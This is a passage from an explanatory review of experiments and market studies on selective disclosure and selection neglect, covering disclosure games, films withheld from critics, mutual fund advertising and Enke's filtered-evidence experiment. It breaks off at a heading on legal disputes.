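If an applicant sends her mathematics mark but not her English mark, the contrast should make an employer suspicious. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether it does. At the University of Maryland, 120 students played 50 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. Half played with one secret number from 1 to 5, as at Harvard. In the other half's game, the sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither. The receiver guessed both, and the computer picked one at random to determine earnings. In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also paid senders for accurate predictions of receivers' guesses, and receivers for accurate estimates of the hidden numbers.

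Senders with two numbers disclosed low ones more often than senders with one. They disclosed 51 per cent of their 2s, compared with 29 per cent in the one-number game, and 16 per cent of their 1s, compared with 6 per cent. Disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. Senders showed exactly one of their two numbers in 37 per cent of rounds, and in 78 per cent of those rounds it was strictly the higher one.

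| | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Guess that senders expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Receivers' estimate of the hidden number | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| Receivers' actual guess | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |

The one-number game closely reproduced the Harvard result. In the two-number game, senders expected receivers to be especially suspicious when only one number was disclosed. But receivers guessed about as high as when both were hidden, and the response gap after partial disclosure was almost 0.8. Receivers who saw a 2 still thought there was a substantial chance that the hidden number was higher, although a sender usually has no reason to show the worse of her two numbers.

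Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated. Receivers could easily see that a number was missing, because "No message" appeared beside the number the sender had shown, but they did not ask why the sender had shown one number and not the other.

The table also suggests that a second number made receivers less skeptical, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only about 30 people played the receiver in each version, and the difference in their estimates when senders hid everything was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that the contrast did not help receivers.

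Senders disclosed more because they overestimated how hard receivers were to fool. Given how receivers guessed, senders would have earned more by hiding more of their low numbers. A rise in disclosure therefore doesn't prove that an audience has become harder to fool. The rise also might not last if senders saw the guesses after each round and learned that they had disclosed more than they needed to. Farina and Leccese gave no feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this would happen.

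### When the worst case is easy to identify

Receivers have done better in some games. Li and Schipper (2020) let senders name any set of numbers that included the true one, so senders could be at least as vague as those in Munich. Deversi and colleagues read the results as evidence that both senders and receivers followed the chain of inferences through many steps on average. Participants played both roles during the experiment, which may have helped receivers understand how senders think. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because playing both roles made no noticeable difference at Harvard when participants received no feedback.

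The structure of the sender's incentives can also make the inference easier. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (2018), Hagenbach and Perez-Richet represented these incentives as a diagram, with an arrow from each type of sender to every type she would like the receiver to mistake her for. In the example of the job applicant, every arrow runs from a lower mark to a higher one. Any set of marks the employer considers therefore has a lowest mark, which nobody else in the set wants to imitate, and the employer can safely assume that a silent applicant has it.

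But preferences can also form a circle. Suppose a firm assigns new recruits to departments. Those best suited to sales want to work in research, those suited to research want to work in management, and those suited to management want to work in sales. If the firm assumes that silent recruits belong in sales, the natural managers will keep quiet. If it assumes they belong in research, the natural salespeople will, and if it assumes management, the natural researchers will. Whatever the firm assumes about silence, some recruits will have a reason to hide what they are best at.

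Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that receivers did better in games without circles, while senders did better in games with them. Receivers also took account of the evidence senders disclosed, and senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully. An identifiable worst case helps receivers but doesn't guarantee a correct guess. Receivers in the games at Harvard, Munich and Maryland still guessed too high, even though those games had no circles.

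### When the skeptical reading is unwelcome

In all of these games, receivers' only reason to prefer one answer to another was that accurate guesses paid more. A patient who hears a vague prognosis, or a student who hears that her essay "has real strengths", may not want to work out what the speaker left unsaid. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested whether people are less skeptical when skepticism would lead them to a painful conclusion. They call skepticism "motivated" when it depends on how much a person likes the conclusion it leads to.

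In two of the four versions, receivers first took an IQ test, and the secret was a noisy measure of how they had ranked against others. In the other two, the secret was a meaningless rank. Senders could give any range of ranks that included the true one. Each receiver played ten games of a single version without feedback, for a total of 2,000 games.

Hagenbach and Saucet also varied the sender's incentives. In one arrangement, she earned more when the receiver guessed a better rank for himself. If she reports "third or better", a Bayesian receiver concludes that he came third, the worst rank in the range. In the other arrangement, she earned more when he guessed a worse rank, so if she reports "third or worse", he should conclude that he came third, the best rank in the range. The reasoning is equally difficult in both cases, but when rank measures intelligence, it leads to the least flattering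 possibility in the first case and the most flattering in the second.

Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism implied a poor IQ rank than when it implied an equally poor but meaningless rank. The more unpleasant the implied IQ rank, the less often they drew the skeptical conclusion. When skepticism implied a good IQ rank, they were about as skeptical as with a meaningless rank, so they were able to reason skeptically about their own intelligence. Hagenbach and Saucet had asked in their registration of the study, *Motivated vs. Skeptical Beliefs* (2022), whether people might be "cognitively able but psychologically reluctant" to read missing evidence skeptically. The results fit that description.

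Receivers were no more skeptical when skepticism led to a flattering conclusion than when the ranks were meaningless. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that people may already have been reasoning as well as they could about meaningless ranks. Receivers who solved more of the IQ puzzles were more skeptical. Li and Schipper had found a similar link between IQ and the depth of receivers' reasoning.

Hagenbach and Saucet report that the main result was not driven by confident receivers sticking to their earlier views. A receiver who already thinks he did well on the test has some reason to doubt that he came last in the range, even if he would be happy to learn the truth, so they asked receivers beforehand how they thought they had ranked. In the two versions with meaningless ranks, receivers were a little less skeptical when the sender wanted them to guess a better rank, which the researchers attribute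 to a slightly more complicated payment rule. This difference doesn't undermine the main comparison, which held the sender's goal fixed and changed only the meaning of the rank. The experiment tested only pride in one's intelligence, so it doesn't show whether moral convictions have a similar effect.

Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of the receiver. In one, he works out the skeptical conclusion and then adjusts his belief to something more comfortable. In the other, he reasons in steps about why the sender was vague, and stops early if he dislikes where the steps are leading. Receivers' guesses were consistent with fewer steps of reasoning when the conclusion was unpleasant. This result fits the second model, but it also fits the first, because a receiver who reached the conclusion and then retreated from it could make the same guess. The difference matters for anyone trying to help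 receivers, because a reminder of what the sender wants might restart reasoning that stopped too soon, but it would tell a receiver who had already reached the conclusion nothing new.

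## Films released without reviews and other cases from markets

The receivers in these experiments were mostly students with a few cents at stake on each guess. Buyers in real markets spend their own money and may have years of practice, so they could be harder to fool. But market data are harder to interpret, because a seller may stay silent when disclosure is costly or when it has no news. To tell whether buyers are naive, one needs to know what they believed or paid, and how good the product turned out to be.

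### Films that open without reviews

Film studios usually show a new film to critics in advance so that reviews appear by opening day. Sometimes they withhold it from critics until it opens to the public. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo used this practice to test the unraveling argument in *To Review or Not to Review* (2012) and extended the analysis in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013).

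Two conditions of the argument hold unusually well for films. Studios have a good idea of how much audiences will like a film because they almost always show it to test audiences first. Disclosure is also cheap, since a screening for critics costs thousands of dollars and a typical film costs tens of millions. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012), a blog summary of the research, reprints a publicity veteran's explanation that a studio withholds a film from critics when it has decided they won't like it.

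The sample contains all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Metacritic, a website that averages the scores of more than 30 critics, had a rating for each withheld film by the Monday after it opened, so the researchers could judge its quality even though the first customers had no reviews to read. Withheld films averaged 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample, and none scored above 67, so a missing review was a reliable sign of lower quality.

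Brown and colleagues compared the revenue of films withheld from critics with that of reviewed films of the same quality, adjusting for the number of cinemas, the production and advertising budgets, the stars, the genre and the release date. Moviegoers who correctly inferred quality from the lack of reviews would overestimate some withheld films and underestimate others but be right on average, so withholding should bring no extra revenue overall. Naive moviegoers would expect a withheld film to be of average quality and would usually be too optimistic.

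| | 2000–2009 | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with complete data | 1,303 | 778 | 525 |
| Films withheld from critics | 136 | 43 | 93 |
| Extra revenue on opening weekend | 23% | 6% (not significant) | 35% |
| Extra total US revenue | 34% | 13% (not significant) | 47% |

These percentages are calculated from the logarithmic coefficients in the regressions. The average withheld film took in $25 million, so an increase of 6 to 35 per cent is worth about $1.5 million to $8.75 million.

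Big films with good prospects are a poor comparison for withheld films, because no studio would withhold them. Brown and colleagues therefore used each film's other features to estimate how likely its studio was to withhold it, and compared withheld films with reviewed films that had been about equally likely to be withheld. They report that the premium rose to between 35 and 55 per cent, but they treat logarithmic differences as percentages, and an exact conversion gives 43 to 70 per cent. When they matched films from 2000–2005 separately, the premium was slightly negative and not significant. The evidence for the premium therefore comes mainly from 93 films released over four years.

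Audience ratings suggest that customers had expected something better. On IMDb, where the public rates films, users gave withheld films about half a point less out of ten than reviewed films of comparable quality. A gap like this would appear if some people bought tickets only because they had overestimated the film.

### Other explanations for the premium

The revenue premium for withheld films was about the same when Brown and colleagues measured quality by the public's ratings instead of critics' ratings. This suggests that the premium doesn't arise just because annoyed critics mark these films down, which would make their revenue look too high for their quality.

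Audiences for some genres may also care less about critics. In an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, comedies and suspense or horror films make up 80 per cent of withheld films but 54 per cent of all films. Yet the draft reports a premium for withheld films in every genre except animation, where the result was due to a single film, *Doogal*. Critics and the public agreed about as closely on withheld films as on other films with low scores.

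Another possibility is that a studio with a bad film and a brilliant trailer withholds the film from critics and promotes it heavily. The premium should then be largest for withheld films with large marketing budgets, but Brown and colleagues found that it was smaller for those films. The executives they interviewed didn't suggest any other hidden advantage.

Some moviegoers may not notice that reviews are missing. At Harvard, a blank screen made the sender's silence obvious, but someone choosing a film may never look for a review. Bad films that critics had reviewed disappointed audiences less than withheld ones, which wouldn't have happened if people often missed reviews of every kind of film. But a person might hear about bad reviews when they exist and never wonder about a film that has none. She would behave exactly like a naive receiver, and revenue figures can't show whether she didn't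 notice the missing reviews or noticed and drew no conclusion.

Studios may have withheld films for reasons that also raised revenue. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 abstract that such selection may affect the results, and in 2013 they warned against reading the premium as causal. In the table, the premium on total revenue is larger than the premium on the opening weekend, although reviews were available from the following Monday. If missing reviews were the only cause, the advantage should have shrunk once reviews appeared. A strong opening weekend may attract later audiences, as the earlier draft suggests, but the films may also have had some appeal that the researchers didn't measure, which could produce the same pattern.

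### What happened once reviews existed

Films usually reach other countries and home video after American critics have reviewed them. If the premium comes from missing reviews, it should disappear in these later markets. The earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, which covers 856 films released up to mid-2006, reports a premium of about 15 per cent in American cinemas. In British and Mexican cinemas and in American video rentals, the estimates were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

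A film's hidden appeal can't easily explain this result, because it should also attract people who rent the film. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 9 percentage points for American cinemas and 10 for rentals, so the gap between them could be partly chance. The draft also covers mostly the years in which the later analysis found no clear premium in the United States. With data up to 2009, Brown and colleagues describe the premium abroad only as "less pronounced", especially in Mexico.

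The film data are reasonably good evidence of naive buyers. Studios' costs or ignorance could explain why some films open without reviews, but not why those films earn more than reviewed films of the same quality and then disappoint people.

### Levels of reasoning

Unraveling requires buyers to follow a chain of inferences to its end. In a levels-of-reasoning model, people follow the same chain but stop after different numbers of steps. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that such models often predict people's initial responses to a game better than equilibrium does. Brown and colleagues fitted one called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each person believes everyone else takes fewer steps than she does.

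Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning ignores the missing reviews and expects a quality of 50. A moviegoer who takes one step thinks everyone else expects 50. She concludes studios will withhold every film below 50, so she expects 25, the average quality of those films. A moviegoer who takes two steps thinks the others are a mixture of these two types.

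The share of people at each level depends on a single number, the average number of steps. In the model's formula (a Poisson distribution), an average of 1.64 means that 19 per cent of people take no steps and 32 per cent take one. Among these two groups, 38 per cent take none and 62 per cent take one. The two-step moviegoer therefore thinks that the others expect, on average,

0.38 × 50 + 0.62 × 25 = 34.5.

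She concludes that studios withhold films below 34.5, and she expects half of that, about 17.

| Steps of reasoning | Share of moviegoers | Quality expected of a withheld film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 50 |
| 1 | 32% | 25 |
| 2 | 26% | 17 |
| 3 | 14% | 14 |
| 4 or more | 8% | about 13 |

Even people who take many steps of reasoning don't conclude that the film is worthless, because they know that less careful moviegoers give studios a reason to hide mediocre films as well as terrible ones. For the same reason, Bayesian employers in a partly naive market guessed 1.5 after silence rather than 1.

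Brown and colleagues estimated an average of 1.64 steps for 2000–2005 and zero for 2006–2009. Moviegoers with these averages would expect withheld films to be at the 25th and 50th percentiles of quality. The films were actually at about the 13th and 24th, so the implied response gaps are 12 and 26 percentile points. Brown and colleagues note that 1.64 is within the range of 1 to 2.5 that laboratory studies usually find, but the estimate has a standard error of 9.9 steps, so the match is weak evidence.

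The levels model does better on the direction of the error. The full-reasoning model, in which moviegoers assume that every withheld film has a quality of zero, predicts that withholding will lower revenue by 10 per cent in the first period and 8 per cent in the second. The levels model predicts increases of 11 and 18 per cent, while the regressions estimate a premium of about 6 and 30 per cent. Overall, the levels model fits only slightly better in the first period and more clearly so in the second. The full-reasoning model's assumption about quality is also too low, because withheld films aren't all worthless. Brown and colleagues tried a version in which moviegoers know the true average quality of withheld films, but it fitted the data much worse.

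According to the same estimates, studios acted as though moviegoers were far more careful than they were. The best-fitting number of steps for studios was 100 in the first period, the highest that the model allowed, and 5 in the second. If moviegoers took no steps after 2005, the model implies that a typical studio would have gained by hiding any below-average film, yet studios withheld only about 18 per cent of their releases. Senders in the Maryland experiment made the same mistake when they disclosed low numbers that they could have profitably hidden. Studios may also have considered things that the model leaves out, such as their reputations.

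The share of films that studios withheld rose from about 6 per cent in the first period to 18 per cent in the second. Brown and colleagues think that studios gradually learned that withholding was profitable. Moviegoers seem to have become more naive over the same years, which is more surprising, since experience should have made them less so. Brown and colleagues suggest, though they call it speculation, that new young customers keep replacing experienced ones, as people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of tickets. The Harvard results suggest another reason. Participants there learned from seeing the hidden number straight after each blank screen, whereas a disappointed moviegoer has to remember that the film had no reviews and connect that with the disappointment.

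### Salad dressing and restaurant hygiene

Nutrition labels were optional on most American food products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket sales records to compare salad dressings before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the higher-fat ones did not. Unraveling had begun with the lowest-fat dressings but stopped early, since fat content still varied widely among the dressings without labels. After the law required labels, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

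The fall could have happened whether buyers were naive or careful. Suppose two dressings without labels contain 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A Bayesian buyer who can't tell them apart expects 15 grams in each. When labels appear, she buys less of the fattier dressing because it is worse than she expected, and more of the other because it is better. Naive buyers who had expected both to be average would buy less of both. To distinguish the two kinds of buyer, one would therefore need to know whether sales fell across all the previously unlabelled dressings, not just the fattiest. Labelling was cheap, so its cost probably doesn't explain why companies left labels off, but they may have doubted that their customers cared about fat.

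In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more responsive to changes in a restaurant's hygiene. They also reported a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods.

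This case is good evidence that disclosure was incomplete, but only weak evidence that buyers were naive. The changes in demand and in inspection scores show that the cards gave customers new information, but not that customers had previously assumed every kitchen was clean. A diner who correctly believes that the average restaurant's hygiene is mediocre will still prefer one with an A once she can recognise it, and restaurants then have a stronger reason to clean their kitchens. Before 1998, restaurants may also have doubted that customers would understand an inspection score in the window, or notice if it wasn't there.

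### Mutual funds that advertise their winners

A company with many investment funds can advertise its best performers and leave out the rest. An advertisement that gives a fund's full record looks complete, even though the company selected which fund to show. Suppose a company runs ten funds whose results depend entirely on luck. On average, the best of the ten will beat about 91 per cent of all funds, so an investor can learn nothing about the company's skill from that fund's record.

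Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. On its own, this shows only that companies choose which funds to advertise, since investors might know this and discount the figures.

Koehler and Mercer ran two controlled experiments to find out whether they do. In the first, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as though nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In the second, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error for a large, well-known company, although people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered.

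These experiments are much better evidence of naivety than the salad dressing or restaurant data, because the cost of disclosure can't explain why investors misread figures they had seen. But the participants were responding to an advertising task, and people may take more care when they invest their savings. Koehler and Mercer conclude that investors generally understand that companies select which funds to advertise, but fail to think about the funds left out. A law that made companies publish the returns of advertised funds would not help, since the advertisements already contain them.

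## Forgetting the evidence that was filtered out: Enke's experiment

In the cases so far, a person or company with something to gain decided what to hide, so receivers may have erred because they misjudged the sender's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ruled out this explanation by using a computer to filter the evidence with a fixed rule that every participant knew. Many participants still formed their beliefs as if the numbers on their screens were the only ones.

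### How the filter worked

In each task, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant had to estimate their average. The task had four steps:

1. The computer showed her one of the six numbers, picked at random.
2. She guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. The computer showed her some of the other five numbers. If she had guessed "above", it showed every number above 100, and if she had guessed "below", every number below 100. If fewer than three numbers qualified, it added others at random until she had seen three.
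4. She estimated the average.

Enke had in mind news outlets and social networks that show people stories matching their existing views. The first guess served only to set the filter. Enke told participants that they would do best on average by following the first number, and they did so 93 per cent of the time.

Participants also had to answer questions about the filter before they could start, such as which numbers the computer would always show to someone who had guessed "above". An experimenter helped anyone who struggled and sent away those who still didn't understand, so ignorance of the rule probably doesn't explain the results. Participants could earn up to €18 for an estimate, but nothing if it was more than about 9.5 points off.

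In the second task, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed "above". Three of the other five numbers were above 100, and the computer showed them: 110, 150 and 110. The participant could tell that the two missing numbers were below 100, because otherwise they would have appeared. Each was therefore 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average, and the correct estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

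A participant who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four on her screen:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130.

The 38 people in the control condition saw the same four numbers and two 70s. In every task, the computer replaced each missing number below 100 with a 70 and each one above 100 with a 130. The 74 people in the filtered condition could have worked out these replacements themselves.

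| Task | First number | Correct estimate | Full-neglect estimate | Average estimate, control | Average estimate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 103.3 | 120 | 104.8 | 107.7 |
| 2 | 150 | 110 | 130 | 109.8 | 119.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 96.7 | 80 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| 4 | 110 | 90 | 100 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 115 | 98.8 | 107.8 |
| 6 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 110.3 | 108.1 |
| 7 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 118.3 | 122.0 |
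| 8 | 130 | 90 | 100 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The control group was within two points of the correct answer in every task, so people could do the averaging. The filter moved estimates towards full neglect in all eight tasks, and the difference from the control group was significant at the 5 per cent level in five of them and at the 10 per cent level in the other three. People who started with a high number overestimated, and people who started with a low one underestimated. This kind of filter can therefore make people's beliefs diverge even when they are all learning about the same thing. Participants earned an average of €6.33 from their estimates in the filtered condition, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

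### Full correction or none

Enke expressed each estimate as a degree of neglect, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is full neglect. An estimate of 120 in the second task, for example, scores 0.5. The average in the filtered condition was 0.49. As in the job market example, this average could reflect partial neglect in everyone or a mixture of two types of people.

For each person, Enke found the degree of neglect that fitted the largest number of their estimates, from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (complete neglect). Of the 224 people in the filtered condition and two variants of it, about 74, or a third, were at or near 0. Another 51, just under a quarter, were at or near 1. The other 99 were elsewhere, most of them in between. Enke puts the combined share at the two extremes at 60 per cent, slightly more than these counts imply. In the control condition, 80 per cent of people were at exactly 0.

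Few of the people between 0 and 1 consistently made a partial correction. On average, only two of their eight estimates fitted the degree of neglect that described them best, compared with 4.5 for people at 0 and 3.4 for people at 1. About half of all participants had at least three estimates that fitted, and 87 per cent of these were at exactly 0 or exactly 1. The less consistent participants had an average degree of neglect of 0.35, so they weren't simply guessing around the correct answer.

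Many participants clearly followed one of the two strategies, but many others followed neither reliably. Rounding may have sharpened this pattern a little, because participants gave a multiple of ten 69 per cent of the time, and most of the correct and full-neglect answers are also multiples of ten. But the same two groups appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, which Enke (2017) described in a draft of *What You See Is All There Is*. About 40 per cent of the 48 people who saw filtered evidence in that version corrected for the filtering almost completely, and most of the others neglected it completely.

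### Unable to correct, or never thinking of it

A participant might fail because she never asks herself what is missing, or because she asks but can't work out the answer. Enke ran several further treatments, most with about 75 people, to separate these explanations.

Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked them to estimate the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, almost 80 per cent gave the right answer, 130. A similar majority gave the right answer for numbers below 100. Participants needed only these two averages to estimate the numbers they hadn't been shown.

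Another treatment had missing numbers but no one-sided filter. The computer drew eight numbers, showed four at random and kept four back. Suppose the four on the screen average 120. The best estimate for each of the others is 100, the average of the whole pool, so the correct answer is

(4 × 120 + 4 × 100) / 8 = 110.

People who remember the missing numbers can get this task right without understanding filters, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 120. If people's trouble were with the logic of filtering, neglect should have vanished, but Enke found about as much of it as before. Participants again divided into those who answered correctly and those who ignored the missing numbers completely.

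This result also suggests that part of the error doesn't come from the evidence being one-sided. In the second task of the main experiment, someone who remembered the two missing numbers but treated them as ordinary draws would have answered 120. Half of the 20-point error therefore comes from forgetting the missing numbers, and the other half from not realizing that they must be low. In the 2017 version, the true value was the average of 15 numbers, of which participants could see at most six. Even people in the control condition, who had no selection to correct for, ignored the other nine and averaged what they saw.

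#### Simpler problems

Enke then varied how hard the averaging was while keeping the missing numbers equally easy to fill in. In both versions, half of the pool was 70s. The other half contained 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the complex version, and only 130s in the simple one. Anyone who had guessed "above" could be certain that any missing number was a 70. In one task, people with the complex pool saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, while people with the simple pool saw four 130s.

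The average degree of neglect was only 0.13 with the simple pool, roughly 0.25 to 0.3 lower than with the complex one. It was also low (0.22) when Enke kept the complex pool but had people average two numbers instead of six. In both easier versions, the median participant made no error. Enke argues that arithmetic takes up attention that people would otherwise give to the missing evidence.

The simple pool may also have helped because half of its numbers were 70s, so a screen with only 130s looks odd and may remind people of the filter. That would still be an effect of attention. It is harder to rule out that some people with the complex pool thought of the missing 70s but left them out to save work, since including them made an already tedious sum longer.

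#### A reminder

In the most direct test, the instructions and the decision screen included a hint to also pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show. The hint didn't mention what those numbers were likely to be or how to use them. The median degree of neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. A reminder would have done little for people who were already thinking about the missing numbers but getting stuck on the calculation. But a hint from an experimenter also implies that the missing numbers matter, so it was slightly more than a reminder. Since the average did not fall to zero, Enke concludes that some participants also had trouble with the logic.

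#### Feedback, effort and disagreement

Feedback did not help. One group first did six practice tasks, learning the true average and their hypothetical earnings after every two, but then showed as much neglect as everyone else in the eight main tasks. This was a limited test, because people got feedback only three times and it didn't include the missing numbers. Receivers in the Harvard disclosure game took about thirty rounds to become accurate, even though feedback showed them exactly what the sender had hidden.

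Enke did not vary the stakes but did record how long people took. Those who took longer made slightly smaller errors, but at that rate someone would need about four extra minutes per task to go from full neglect to the correct answer. The average task took 48 seconds, and people in the control condition, who were nearly always right, took 52. Laziness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the neglect, which fits the Harvard finding that receivers did no better at ten times the usual pay.

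Disagreement didn't prompt most people to reconsider either. In the earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had seen the same evidence, then let them revise their own. Most made no change, whether or not they had corrected for the filter. Those who had neglected it were fairly confident in their approach, and they couldn't tell from a different estimate what they had left out.

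On this evidence, selection neglect in a simple setting is largely a failure of attention. People treat the visible sample as if it were all the evidence and estimate competently from it, which helps explain why their errors are so exact. Someone who sensed that something was wrong would probably adjust her estimate a little, but 51 people gave the exact average of the numbers they saw. Enke warns that the experiment was deliberately easy, and that outside the laboratory people who do think of the missing evidence may still be unable to correct for it.

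### A hundred rounds of filtered experience

People often have to learn about a filter from experience. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, gave 134 people at New York University 100 rounds to do so. In each round, the participant recommended either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project's payoff varied between 1.25 and 4.75 and appeared on the screen beforehand. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. The participant learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority chose it.

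A quarter of the risky projects were good, but participants had to discover this. For 68 people, the computers made recommendations at random. For the other 66, the computers always recommended a good project and recommended a bad one a third of the time, so good projects were more likely to go ahead and be seen.

Suppose a participant considers 12 risky projects, three good and nine bad, and recommends the risky option half the time. All three good projects go ahead. On average, three of the bad ones also go ahead, one because both computers recommend it and two because she and one computer do. She sees six results, half of them good, although only a quarter of the 12 projects are good.

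If she takes the results at face value and doesn't mind risk, she will recommend the risky project whenever the safe one pays less than a cut-off of 3, the average of 5 and 1. If the computers choose at random, her cut-off should be 2. If the computers are informed, they disagree only about bad projects. Her vote matters only when they disagree, so her cut-off should fall to 1, and she should never recommend the risky project.

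In the supplement to *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa report that among people whose choices settled down, the average cut-off was 1.90 with random computers and 2.29 with informed ones, a difference in the wrong direction. Only a couple of participants understood the filter, although every screen listed the full history, including how each computer had voted. Anyone who looked only at the rounds her own vote decided would have seen that the risky project was bad every time.

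The rise was smaller than full neglect predicts, even after Esponda and Vespa allowed for people's dislike of risk. They found that the median participant gave rounds in which their own vote had been decisive four to five times as much weight as other rounds. This reduced the error only slightly, because such rounds made up just a third of the total. Participants also had little reason to search for a better strategy, since a person who ignored the filter and didn't mind risk would still have earned about 94 per cent of the best possible payoff.

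### Projects that other people chose

Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can visit the ones that exist, but not the ones that nobody thought worth opening. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) used an investment game to study how people learn from such selected examples. Each project had three scores, drawn at random from 1 to 10, and succeeded if they added up to at least 22. Before deciding whether to invest, an investor saw only one of the three scores, along with the results of only those earlier projects in which other people had invested.

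Suppose her project scores 8 on the quality she can see. It will succeed if the other two scores add up to at least 14, which happens 28 per cent of the time. She looks up earlier projects that also scored 8. If their investors could see one of the other scores, and invested only when it was 7 or more, 55 per cent of those projects succeeded. The record is accurate, but it makes her project look nearly twice as likely to succeed as it is.

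Barron and colleagues explained to participants exactly how scores determined success, so nobody needed the record at all. Participants relied on it heavily anyway and invested too optimistically. Their 2023 working paper version of *Everyday econometricians* describes two changes that altered the error in the way selection neglect predicts:

- The error disappeared when investors could recognise the features that had led earlier investors to choose a project. If everyone looks at the same score, the earlier investors who saw an 8 had no further information with which to pick the better projects, and the success rate among those projects is the true 28 per cent.
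- The error grew when a computer that made no mistakes replaced one of three human investors. A more discerning investor chooses better projects, so the record she leaves behind looks rosier to people who take it at face value.

The second result is uncomfortable, because it means that careful people can make naive people worse off just by choosing well.

Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment, online, to test whether investors were overoptimistic or simply enjoyed taking risks. They compared each person's investment with her choices in two lotteries that had the same prizes and stated the odds. One lottery used the correct odds, and the other used the odds that a fully naive person would infer from the record. If someone invested as she did in the second lottery, her beliefs were naive, whatever her taste for risk. By this measure, an overwhelming majority were at least partly naive.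 Simplifying how the projects were generated reduced naivety, as simplifying the pool of numbers had in Enke's experiment, but a substantial amount remained.

### Knowing that something is missing, but not what

The participants in Enke's experiment knew exactly how the information was filtered, which is rare outside a laboratory. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about the filter. Each of 186 students in Valencia had a virtual urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten periods, the computer drew five balls, replacing each before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball drawn, but each blue ball with a probability of only 10 per cent. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn contained, and a correct guess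 could earn €10.

One group knew the whole procedure. A second knew that the computer made five draws and showed only some of them, but not how it chose which ones. A third knew only that they would see between zero and five balls.

| | Knew the rule | Knew that draws were missing | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of guesses that were 60 (true share: one third) | 31.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Average guess in period 1 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 45.6 |
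| Average guess in period 10 | 36.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Students who won the €10 | 54.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% |

People who knew the rule showed no overall bias. This seems to conflict with Enke's results, but López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the correction being much easier here. A student who sees only two red balls from five draws knows that the other three were blue, so she can divide two by five to find that 40 per cent of the draws were red. Individuals still weren't very accurate. Only 57 per cent of guesses in this group were the best available, and about 16 per cent fitted better with the visible balls alone.

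Students who knew only that some draws were missing did not do significantly better than students who didn't know any were missing. Both groups became more biased and more confident as the evidence accumulated. They were about as confident as the people who knew the rule, even though many were seeing almost entirely red samples and no urn could be more than 60 per cent red.

Unlike Enke, López-Pérez and colleagues think that people may well realise the sample could be biased but don't know how to reason about an unknown filter, so they proceed as if there were none. The similarity between the second and third groups supports this view, because a pure failure of attention should have been less common among people who knew that draws were missing. But the evidence isn't decisive, since a line in the instructions is easier to forget over ten periods than a hint that stays on the screen. It is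 also harder to say that these students made a mistake, because there is no single correct estimate without the rule, although the lopsided samples should at least have made them less confident.

The two accounts are compatible if a reminder helps only people who can act on it. Enke's participants knew that a missing number was 70 on average, so they could include that value in the sum once they remembered that a number was missing. The students in Valencia knew that balls were missing but didn't know what to substitute for them. A general warning that an adviser, human or AI, is selective may leave people in the same position as those students. When an interested sender filters the evidence, nobody announces the rule for what is left out, but a receiver who considers what the sender wants can often work out which way the missing evidence points.

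## Hearing one side of a legal dispute

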